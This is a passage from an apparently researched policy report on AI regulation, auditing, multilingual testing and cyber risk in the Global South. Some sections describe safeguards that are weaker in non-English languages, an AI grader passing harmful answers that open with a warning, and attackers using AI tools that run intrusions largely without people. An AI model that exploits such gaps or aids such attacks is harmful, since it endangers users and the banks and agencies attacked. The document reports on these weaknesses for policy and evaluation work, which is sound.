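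More staff would not necessarily have changed the best-known cases. Brazil's small authority negotiated nearly the same terms from Meta as Ireland's did, and Nigeria's consumer commission won before the tribunal. A few good lawyers can run one big case, but they can't visit 600 lenders, check whether each gives rejected borrowers a review, and return six months later to check for changes. Chowdhury and Das cite the AGILE Index 2025, a comparison of 40 countries in which middle-income countries trailed richer ones by over 40 points on their ability to put AI regulation into practice. Their argument is much stronger for routine supervision than for single disputes with famous companies.

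### The EU's own delays

The EU has had trouble carrying out its AI Act as well. Member states had to name national enforcement authorities by August 2025, but Chowdhury and Das reported in April 2026 that only eight of the 27 had formally done so. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply missed their deadline and were then due in late 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had about 140 staff. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, and EU lawmakers agreed in 2026. Most of these duties, including those on human oversight, will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices will start in August 2028.

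Chowdhury and Das conclude that if the EU cannot keep pace, poorer countries have little hope of doing so with a similar law. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji also worry about enforcement capacity in countries that follow the EU's example. The inference is reasonable for the high-risk duties, because a country that copies them will also need standards, assessment bodies and inspectors, all ready at roughly the same time.

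Limited regulatory capacity is a weaker argument against shorter laws. The EU's bans on social scoring and some other uses took effect in February 2025, well before the technical standards were ready, because complying with a ban doesn't require them. Kenya's registration duty was similarly simple. The EU's delay also had a political cause, since companies had lobbied hard for more time. Brazil's right to human review was removed under similar pressure, and neither Brazil nor the EU lacked people who understood the rules.

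### What existing law can reach, and which cases are missing

None of the four main cases relied on an AI statute. Kenya used data protection law and its constitution, Nigeria used data protection, consumer and competition law, Brazil used data protection law, and the Argentine groups relied on constitutional rights. This is good evidence for the capacity-first view that a government can start with the law it has. Advocates of early law can answer that these data protection laws were recent, and that Kenya's passed only a year before its commissioner took office. If Kenya's parliament had waited for an experienced regulator, Justice Aburili would have had no registration duty to apply to Worldcoin.

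Existing law covered these cases because each involved collecting, sharing or searching personal data. It fits less well when a company holds the data lawfully but its software gets the answer wrong. For example, a lender's software may misread a payslip that the borrower fully consented to share. Data protection laws often require accurate data, which would help that borrower, but they seldom require anyone to test how often a model errs across thousands of people. New AI statutes could add the most by requiring such tests.

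These cases are not a random sample. Journalists and campaigners write about actions against well-known companies, and claimants are more likely to sue where they expect to win. Failures get less attention. In the same month as the Lagos ruling, another Nigerian court dismissed a $25 million privacy claim against Meta because the claimant produced too little evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). That claimant had to prove what happened inside a company's computers, and most people refused a loan or welfare payment by software would face the same problem.

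The conduct was also unusually visible. Kenyans queued in public to have their eyes scanned, Meta announced its new privacy policy, and Buenos Aires told people it was using facial recognition, though it hid some of the searches. The countries also have active courts and organisations that know how to use them. The cases therefore provide very little evidence about enforcement in Chad or South Sudan.

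Regulators could supply better evidence from their own files. Kenya's commissioner could randomly sample 200 complaints about automated lending and publish how many led to an investigation, how many led to an order, and how many of those orders lenders had obeyed six months later. If most complaints ended in a remedy, Kenya would have good reason to extend such rights to other sectors now. If the office had looked at only a few, it would do better to improve enforcement in lending first.

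## Why AI systems in use are so rarely tested independently

A rejected borrower would have a much stronger complaint if someone outside the lender had already measured how often its software makes mistakes, but in most of the Global South nobody has. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published audits and assessments of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia, and found fewer than twenty in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

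Independent testing might be rare because too few people know how to do it, nobody pays for it, testers cannot access the systems, or nobody is required to order tests. If the problem is a lack of skill, governments should train testers, but newly trained testers will find no work if the problem is that nobody has to order tests.

### What the count includes

For Galdon Clavell and Magaard, only an independent, documented test of a specific system in use, or close to it, is an audit. They leave out journalism, campaigning and surveys of how ready a country is for AI. They name six published audits:

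- one of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals about deteriorating patients;
- one of a system in Salta, Argentina, that predicted which adolescents would become pregnant;
- the court-ordered examination of facial recognition in Buenos Aires;
- three academic tests in India of commercial face and speech recognition services.

They found none in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

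The total depends on whether less rigorous assessments are included and how they are counted. GobLab, a laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile, has assessed more than a dozen government models since 2021 and publishes summaries instead of full reports. Counting each of these models separately would raise the total above twenty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that the strictest reading gives ten to fifteen cases. They are auditors, so they stand to gain if funders decide that audits are too rare, and their own group, Eticas, did much of the work listed.

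They also seem to overlook medicine. The randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda's clinics in Nairobi examined the effects of one system in use and published the results, which comes close to their definition of an audit. So do some studies of tuberculosis software. Including these would raise the African count above zero, but it would not add any audits of systems used in welfare, policing or credit.

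Britain is the main point of contrast. A 2024 government study identified 524 firms there that sell AI assurance, a broad term for checking and certifying AI systems, though only 84 specialise in it. The comparison is imperfect because it sets a count of firms against published reports, and much of the firms' work probably goes only to their clients. A review of published audits of online platforms, which found that 84% used Western samples, is a better guide to the imbalance.

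### Robot Laura

By 2021 Robot Laura had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. It estimates a patient's risk from the last five sets of vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation, taken over 24 hours. Doctors at each hospital help set the level that triggers an alert. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit the system and published the report in 2021.

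The developer supplied 2,874 patient records from one hospital in southern Brazil. Eticas compared the software's predictions with what had happened to the patients, and broke down the results by age and sex. The developer had trained the model to predict death in hospital, and had set it to raise too many alerts so that it would miss fewer patients.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 31.2% | 26.2% |
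| Share who died | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| Share of alerts that were correct, ages 18 to 39 | 67.9% | 39.3% |

About six in ten alerts for younger women were therefore false. The model also missed too many cases among women aged 18 to 39. The disparity ratio for missed cases in this group was 1.43, above the 1.25 that Eticas treated as the acceptable limit. A hospital cannot fix both problems by changing the alert threshold, because a lower threshold for young women would catch more of those in danger but also send nurses to even more who are not. Eticas recommended warning staff about the weakness, recalibrating the model and testing it again.

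The figures for young women are less certain than those for all patients. If half the records belonged to women, a fifth of those women were under 40, and these younger women died at the average rate for women, the audit included about 35 deaths in this group. Younger women usually die less often than older ones, so the actual number was probably smaller. The hospital may also differ from the other sites.

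Even so, no nurse could have noticed this pattern, because each sees only a few such patients. The audit needed a spreadsheet of outcomes, free software for measuring bias and a developer willing to share records. It shows that outsiders can test a consequential system in a middle-income country when the developer cooperates and the funder agrees to publish.

### Thirteen cheaper assessments

Between 2022 and 2026 Eticas also worked with a programme of the German development agency GIZ to assess thirteen AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The systems included landslide warnings in Rwanda, a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya, software that spots diseased cashew plants in Ghana, and crop mapping in the Indian state of Telangana.

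These reviews were lighter than audits. A team answered a survey, shared its documents, code and data, and then went through the system in detail with Eticas and local experts. Eticas looked for problems with bias, privacy, reliability, governance and security, and wrote a report with suggested fixes. For an app that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, it recommended a better balance of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any release. A service that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had careful checks on the accuracy of its answers but no plan for handling an AI failure. Several organisations supplied the data, model and service, which raised the question of who must act when a farmer gets bad advice.

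Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that evaluation is feasible and cheap in poor countries. The assessments support the claim that it is feasible, at least for teams that want to take part. The claim that it is cheap rests on their word, because they call the budgets modest but give no figures. Most of the systems were at an early stage, when changing the training data is easy and officials have no decisions to defend. None of the thirteen was used to decide who gets welfare or whom the police stop. An interior ministry would probably be less willing to have its facial recognition system evaluated than a team that maps crops.

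The teams also had little to gain. One that followed every recommendation would receive no certificate and no advantage in bidding for public contracts.

### Skill, money, access or obligation

Few people in the Global South have the skills to audit AI systems, but some do. The University of Buenos Aires laboratory that audited the pregnancy system in Salta had only the system's published method to work from, but still found contaminated training data and bias in the database. The Indian researchers adapted an American method for testing face recognition, and found that services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. Auditing experience is rare in rich countries too. In a survey of people who said they worked in algorithmic auditing, only 37% had ever taken part in an audit.

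Auditing each of the 234 Latin American algorithms once would occupy roughly 156 people for a year, or 31 people for five years, if each audit takes two auditors four months. At $50,000 an audit, the total would be $11.7 million, less than 0.3% of what Brazil alone has committed to its AI plan. The staffing and price are assumptions, but the region could afford even three times as much, and audits lack money mainly because nobody sets it aside for them.

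Lack of access is a more serious obstacle to independent testing than Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest. They call the AI "black box" largely a myth, since an auditor can study what happened to people without seeing the model. But the auditor must first know that the system exists and have records of what happened, and they say themselves that developers have no incentive to collect such data. Researchers could rarely establish who runs the 234 listed systems or whether they are still in use. Some of the most telling findings on the child-welfare model, such as its scoring of age groups missing from its training data, came from inside access. Amnesty never had that access to Telangana's Samagra Vedika.

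Institutions also withhold some test results. Eticas completed three full audits in Latin America, but the institutions that commissioned them released only the one on Robot Laura. They withheld the child-welfare audit and an audit of a national job-matching system with more than 25,000 registered job seekers. Releasing both would have taken no extra skill and hardly any money.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that AI systems are rarely tested independently because no one is obliged to test them. Their own work fits this explanation. Every evaluation they carried out happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. Health AI has the best record of published tests in the South, which also supports their explanation, because journals, ethics committees and health authorities expect evidence before doctors adopt a tool.

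A legal duty to test can also fail. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered have done so, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The law gives employers wide discretion to decide that their software isn't covered. A duty to test therefore needs clear coverage, a right of access for the auditor and a deadline for publication. The lack of such a duty explains most of the shortage of independent tests in Latin America and India. In sub-Saharan Africa, nobody has yet paid for enough audits to show how quickly people would develop the skills to do them.

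### Testing in languages other than English

Auditors of chatbots and other language software also need test material, which takes time to create even if a contract requires it. The best-known test set for language models, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions written in American English. Testing a model in another language usually means translating them. *IrokoBench* (2024) provided human translations into 16 African languages, including 500 MMLU questions per language. For Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, the translators worked from a French version, so a mistake in the French could pass into all three.

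A translated test keeps the assumptions of the original. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tests models in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya, warns that translated test sets add bias and noise and retain questions about American laws and customs. A clinic in Dakar gains little from a model that knows American law in Wolof, and the test may not cover the illnesses the clinic treats. A model's score can therefore be too low because the translation is poor, or too high because the test omits local subjects.

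Machine translation is cheaper, but it is worst in the languages that most need testing. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that developers often build safety data by machine translation, so faults can go unnoticed where the translation is weak.

The alternative is to write new questions with native speakers, as researchers did in 16 languages for the Afri-MCQA set. MBZUAI's *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa* reports that models also had trouble with the set's questions about African culture when asked in English. A health ministry therefore could not solve the whole problem by first translating each user's question into English.

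The gap was very large two years ago. *IrokoBench* put it at about 45% on average between African languages and languages such as English. Azime and colleagues report later results from a test that covers seven tasks in English and 14 African languages, with scores out of 100:

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
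| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

A ministry that compared these four models in English would find almost no difference between them, but in African languages the best scores 23 points more than the worst. The two Gemma models are the only ones a ministry could download and run on its own computers, so avoiding dependence on a foreign supplier meant accepting a larger drop in score in Hausa or Zulu than in English.

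All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The averages also hide differences between tasks. In African languages, GPT-4.1 was nearly as good at recognising what a user wants as it was in English (84.4 against 87.8), but it was much worse at judging whether one statement follows from another than in English (67.5 against 88.5). A chatbot built on it might send a claimant to the right page and then misapply the rule on that page.

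Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but Azime and colleagues found enough material to rank only 58. They rate 15 of those "fully ready" for safety benchmarks, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba. The rating depends on how much text exists online, how well a model already translates the language, how many people speak it, and whether a country where it is spoken has an AI policy. These criteria make sense for deciding where a benchmark can succeed soonest, but they give the lowest priority to the languages that models handle worst.

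### When a model should hand over to a person

Where reviewers are scarce, an agency might let a model answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to an official. This works only if the model is more confident when it is right. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested this with seven open models on the African version of MMLU. For a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, the models were more confident in the right one 82% of the time in English but only 60% in African languages, compared with 50% by chance.

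Grimbly turns this into a practical measure. Let a model answer a share $\kappa$ of the questions, starting with those it is surest of, and let $r(\kappa)$ be the share of these answers that are wrong. The measure is

$$\max\{\kappa : r(\kappa) \le r_{\text{English}}\}$$

where $r_{\text{English}}$ is the same model's error rate when it answers everything in English. It gives the largest share of questions the model can answer in another language without becoming less reliable than it is in English.

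Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong in English and 60% wrong in Yoruba. If it could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it could answer 57% of the Yoruba questions at its English error rate, by giving every right answer (40% of the total) and adding wrong ones until they made up 30% of the answers given. On average, the real models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, with a plausible range of 5.1% to 10.4%. An agency that received 1,000 such questions would have to send about 924 to its staff.

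Adjusting the confidence scores so that answers marked "80% sure" are right 80% of the time does not help, because the answers stay in the same order. The questions may be part of the problem, since the gap in confidence nearly disappeared when Grimbly compared the African results with only the hardest English questions. But whatever the cause, an official with 924 messages to answer has the same workload.

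The models tested were fairly small, and large commercial ones may judge themselves better. The questions came from school and university subjects, so a welfare office would need to repeat the test with its own questions. Grimbly had to leave out three models adapted for African languages because they did no better than guessing, even in English. For now, a locally adapted model does not necessarily reduce the need for human reviewers.

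### The network of government institutes

Some governments have set up their own bodies to test AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a notice from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists them as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only Kenya and Singapore belong to the Global South, and Singapore is richer than most of the other members. India has a safety institute but is not on the list.

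The network's joint tests have covered multiple languages from the start. In a pilot in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams put one model through three test sets, one of which covered fourteen languages, mainly to learn how to test together. Singapore then led a larger exercise with most of the other members, including Kenya, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi. Safeguards against harmful requests tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

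The teams learned as much about testing as about the models. One Telugu prompt, taken from a Japanese test set, asked about the parentage of a person in Yokohama. The model invented facts and mixed Telugu with English in its reply. A team from Canada that translated a set into Cantonese found that one prompt, meant to get the model to breach T. S. Eliot's copyright, described something legal in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

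They also tested whether another AI model could grade the answers, which would save a lot of human work. The AI grader and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 15% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI grader accepted it. Countries will therefore still need native speakers to check such tests. The results rest on a single run per language and few graders, and both models were old by the time the report appeared in January 2026.

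Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the institutes are designed to look for dangers in frontier models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and that none has a mandate to monitor systems in use. They argue that the North has other forms of scrutiny besides its institutes, but most of the South has no others.

The criticism is right about mandates but a little too harsh about the work. The multilingual exercise covered privacy, crime and intellectual property rather than catastrophic risks. In 2026 the network completed its first guide for independent evaluators, and Singapore's institute published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions instead of the model alone. France's institute wrote about what to test first when time, computing power and expertise are short, as they are in most of the Global South. A Kenyan auditor could use all of this, but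 would still need someone to hire them and give them access to the system.

Defenders of the institutes can reply that frontier testing protects every country. People in Lagos and London use the same models, so if British testers find a fault and the developer fixes it, people in both cities benefit. Few countries could afford to repeat the work, and most would gain little from it.

This is a good reply for faults that lie in the model itself and appear in any language. It does not help the families that Samagra Vedika excluded or the children whom the welfare model scored, because neither system is a frontier model. Even an agency that builds on a frontier model adds its own documents, instructions and cut-off scores, and any of these can introduce errors that testers in a London laboratory would never see. Testing frontier models and testing the systems agencies use complement each other,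 but nearly all the public money goes to testing frontier models.

### African and Indian efforts

The University of Cape Town started the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance in September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center and led the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, co-leads the hub. The Canadian and British governments fund it. The hub does research, training and policy work, and is working with community organisations to compile registers of the harms that AI does to women and girls. Auditors could use these registers to decide which systems to examine first.

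The hub would need firm rules on conflicts of interest before it tested commercial products. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the center's partners, and Google paid for one of the center's courses.

The Global Center also helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which began at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its fifteen members include the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Masakhane African Languages Hub and the Latin American group Derechos Digitales. They plan to assess AI with the communities it affects and to share methods across regions. Unlike the government institutes, they have no official standing, so a ministry can refuse to work with them.

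India's government is working with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, on a sandbox for testing AI systems. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that participants at an October 2026 workshop agreed on what the sandbox would need to check fairness, robustness and safety before a system is widely used. A voluntary sandbox tests only the systems that agencies submit, so it would have caught the errors in Samagra Vedika only if Telangana had submitted the system with records as messy as the real ones.

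Engineering News' *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation* reports that Britain is also helping to pay for a £2.75 million programme of experiments on which AI tools bring real benefits in Africa and Asia. The research centre J-PAL, known for randomised trials of anti-poverty schemes, will run it with the research group IDinsight. Such experiments show whether people do better on average with a tool than without it. Robot Laura might well pass, because it could save lives overall while still working poorly for younger women. Experiments should therefore report results by group or come with an audit.

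GobLab in Chile is probably the closest the Global South has to a permanent local tester. It has worked with government agencies to assess their models repeatedly, and it keeps a public list of the algorithms the state uses. It still depends on agencies to cooperate, but Chile's procurement rules now cover bias and algorithmic auditing, which gives agencies a reason to bring in an evaluator before they sign a contract for new software.

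## Who bears the costs and risks of frontier AI

Testing a frontier model in London may protect people everywhere, but countries still bear the burden of foreign rules and risks they had no part in creating. A small software company in Nairobi may have to follow rules written in Brussels, while a bank in the same city has to fend off attackers who use models built in California. The company can avoid the rules by staying out of the European market, but the bank has no similar way to avoid being attacked.

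### How EU rules reach companies abroad

Suppose the Nairobi company makes software that ranks job applicants, and an employer in Dublin buys it. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and applies to anyone who sells it in the EU. The company must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and run a quality management system. It must also appoint a representative inside the EU, an expense that an Irish competitor doesn't have. Keeping the software in Nairobi would not exempt the company, because the Act also applies if the employer sends applications there and uses the rankings that come back.

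The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Outside China, hardly any company in the Global South builds such models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Most Southern companies will therefore deal with the Act as makers of products that use other companies' models.

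The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence abroad the Brussels Effect. A company may find it cheaper to sell one EU-compliant product everywhere than to maintain several versions, or a government may use an EU law as a template for its own. National laws based on EU templates affect many more firms, since a lender that sells nothing in Europe still has to follow the law in its own country.

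Some governments have moved away from the template. Okolo and Raji point out that the African Union's AI strategy sorts risks by kind, whereas the EU sorts them by severity. The African Union's four categories are environmental risks, such as electronic waste and pressure on water supplies; system-level risks, such as bias; structural risks, such as unemployment; and risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. A data centre that strains a town's water supply matters much more under this scheme than under the EU's.

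Outside pressure comes from the United States and China as well as Brussels. According to Cai and Guan, the United States shapes other countries' choices through its frontier developers, cloud services, export controls and safety testing, and China does so through infrastructure deals and open models. In June 2026 Grenada's prime minister, Dickon Mitchell, told Caribbean ministers that small states must respond together to fast-changing global rules on AI and data, according to the Caribbean Community (CARICOM, 2026).

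### What compliance might cost

The most often quoted cost figures come from a 2021 study for the Commission by the research centre CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, three years before the Act became law. They estimated that a company would spend €29,277 to make one high-risk system comply with the planned requirements. Of this, €10,733 was for accuracy and robustness, €7,764 for human oversight, and the rest for records, information for users and training data. An external assessment would cost up to about €23,000 more.

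The total is roughly €52,000. Because this cost is fixed, it takes up 52% of revenue for a firm earning €100,000 a year and 0.52% for one earning €10 million.

The arithmetic is right, but €52,000 is a poor guide to what either firm would pay. The researchers assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop, which a firm earning €100,000 would rarely build. If compliance costs shrank in proportion, they would be only about €6,100 for a €20,000 system. But some of the paperwork takes just as long for a small system, so the real cost probably lies between €6,100 and €52,000. The final law also lets most makers of high-risk software assess it themselves, and the Nairobi company would not need the external assessment.

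In 2021, the Commission expected a company to spend only €6,000 to €7,000 on the requirements for the same €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, partly because it assumed that firms already did much of the work. But that year the researchers separately priced a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. Start-ups usually don't have the kind of system that a large maker of medical devices already has.

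| Forecast for one system | Cost | Share of €100,000 revenue | Share of €1 million | Share of €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's estimate, upper end | €14,500 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Study's estimate, requirements only | €29,277 | 29% | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| With external assessment | €52,000 | 52% | 5.2% | 0.52% |
| With a new quality management system as well, lower end | €245,000 | 245% | 24.5% | 2.45% |

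The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, soon used the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers objected that the estimate applied the worst case to far too many systems. They expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk, and the full cost would fall only on firms that had none of the required practices in place.

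These are all forecasts that predate the law, and few actual costs will arise until most of the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

How much an exporter can sell matters more. At a 20% profit margin, the Nairobi company would need €260,000 of EU sales, or €65,000 a year for four years, to recover €52,000. An established Indian software firm could manage that easily, but many African start-ups could not. The Act offers small companies some relief, including lower assessment fees and priority places in regulatory sandboxes, though the priority places are only for those with an office in the EU.

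### Protection that importing countries do not pay for

Southern countries can also benefit from EU law without writing their own rules or hiring inspectors. If a hospital in Dakar buys a tumour classifier that a German firm built to EU standards, it comes with activity logs, a manual and a stop button. When European officials require fixes to a frontier model, its users in Lagos get them too.

The classifier may be less accurate in Dakar than in Germany. The Act requires developers to use data that suit the place where they intend the system to work, so good results on German patients and scanners don't guarantee good results there. A patient in Dakar doesn't gain the Act's right to an explanation either, because a Senegalese hospital treating its own patients is outside the law. The buyer may also pay part of the compliance costs through a higher price.

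Companies can withhold protections from some markets when it is easy to treat them differently. In April 2018, a month before the EU's data protection law took effect, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones. Facebook said it would offer everyone the same privacy controls, but those users could no longer rely on EU law to enforce them. Software makes this easy because a setting can depend on where the user lives. Users outside a regulated market therefore benefit more reliably from safety features built into the model itself than from protections a company can switch off by country.

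### Who hears about a security flaw first

A flaw in shared software puts its users at risk, but they can also share the fix. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Anyone could download the fixes, but someone had to install them on each server.

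Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and AI speeds up that work. If an organisation takes $p$ days to install a fix and attackers need $a$ days to build a working attack, it is exposed for

$$\max(0,\; p-a)$$

days. Suppose AI cuts $a$ from 14 days to two. A company that installs fixes in three days goes from no exposure to one day. A ministry that takes 60 days goes from 46 days to 58. Faster attacks make even well-run organisations vulnerable, but the ministry was already in serious trouble. The feared wave of attacks on PHP sites had not arrived by 26 October, when SC Media UK reported successful attacks only on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers.

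Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption take much longer to fix. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

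*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will not publish their methods. This is sensible, since a published method would help attackers before most of the world had switched, and telling fewer people lowers the risk of a leak. But it leaves the US government and two American companies to decide who gets time to prepare. The Record reported in December that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. It is unclear whether officials in Brasília, Nairobi or New Delhi got a similar briefing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even in the United States, conflicting warnings unsettled markets for a week before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

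A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca explains why a head start is worth so much. Let $x$ be the number of years some data must stay secret, $y$ the years an organisation needs to change its encryption, and $z$ the years until attackers can break the old kind. The data are at risk if

$$x + y > z$$

because attackers can copy encrypted files now and read them later. Take patient records that must stay secret for ten years, and suppose attackers will need 12. A company that can switch in six months is safe, since 10.5 is less than 12. A health ministry that needs six years is not, though it faces exactly the same weakness. Many organisations in poorer countries depend on foreign suppliers to update their software, so they can do little to shorten $y$ themselves.

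American organisations also had a head start in using AI for cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, before any general release. The partners it named at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were based in the United States. One of them, the Linux Foundation, supports free software that runs on servers worldwide, so some of the fixes to that software helped the South at no charge. But a Kenyan bank's own payment system, for example, gets no such help unless the bank or its supplier is given access to a comparable model.

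### How ready the defenders are

India shows how hard it is to act even on a clear warning. On 9 October 2026 its national response team, CERT-In, warned about a campaign against lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, and it updated the warning in early November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). The attackers often struck at weekends and on holidays, using publicly available AI tools that write attack scripts, adapt malware to a system's responses and carry out much of the work without people. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that intrusions continued at some firms that had taken corrective measures, and that in several cases the attackers came back through weaknesses the firms had only partly fixed.

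These firms had been told what to look for, but they also needed people to finish the repairs and keep watch on a Sunday. India's central bank has stepped up scrutiny of cybersecurity and financial institutions are hiring security chiefs, but skilled staff are scarce, according to Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's *AI Threat*, the central bank also has a committee, Q-SAFE, looking into stronger protection for financial transactions and sensitive data.

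High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). High-income countries have about twice as many people, so the gap per person is roughly forty to one. The comparison doesn't account for the quality of the teams, and it leaves out middle-income countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya, where most people in the Global South live.

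Low-income countries also have fewer online services to attack, which lowers the total damage, but an attack may still be severe for a country whose few digital systems include its only payment network.

### What small states asked for in Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, twelve days before the two companies announced the encryption weaknesses. The organisers expected about 150 participants, in person or online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Military uses of AI were not on the agenda. French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, sent video messages.

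Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley made the most specific demands. When asked, she agreed that a frontier developer should be liable if its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government needs a "kill switch" to disconnect the country from a developer's models in a crisis, and wanted this to be a condition of sale (allAfrica, 2026).

A kill switch would stop a faulty service that Barbadian agencies use through a developer's servers. It would not stop an agent that attacks a Barbadian bank from abroad, because that agent's operator is not a customer in Barbados. It also could not shut down an open model running on an attacker's own computer. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so it would probably have to buy jointly with its neighbours to get developers to accept a kill switch as a condition of purchase.

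Liability would in principle cover the hacked bank. The bank would first have to prove which system attacked it, and the evidence would probably be in the developer's records. It might then have to sue in an American court. Mottley says who should pay but doesn't explain how a small state would collect the money.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk and wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot carry these out alone. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. Reports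 of these incidents may be the most useful part of the proposal for a bank in Bridgetown or Accra, if they arrive in time to act on.

The summit's agreed results were modest. Gill had said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the one-year target.

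Participants also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Finland and Norway had already issued a call on the subject, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Macron wanted to make market access depend on accepting the principles of a similar French appeal. Such a condition would have much more influence if the EU imposed it than if Barbados did.

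Guterres told the summit that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That number seems too high, because 92 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration by March, leaving only about 101 UN members that could have been newcomers.

### Whether frontier risk is a Southern priority

Many people in the Global South doubt that their governments should spend scarce time on frontier AI. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who runs a research institute in the United States, made this argument with three co-authors in March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

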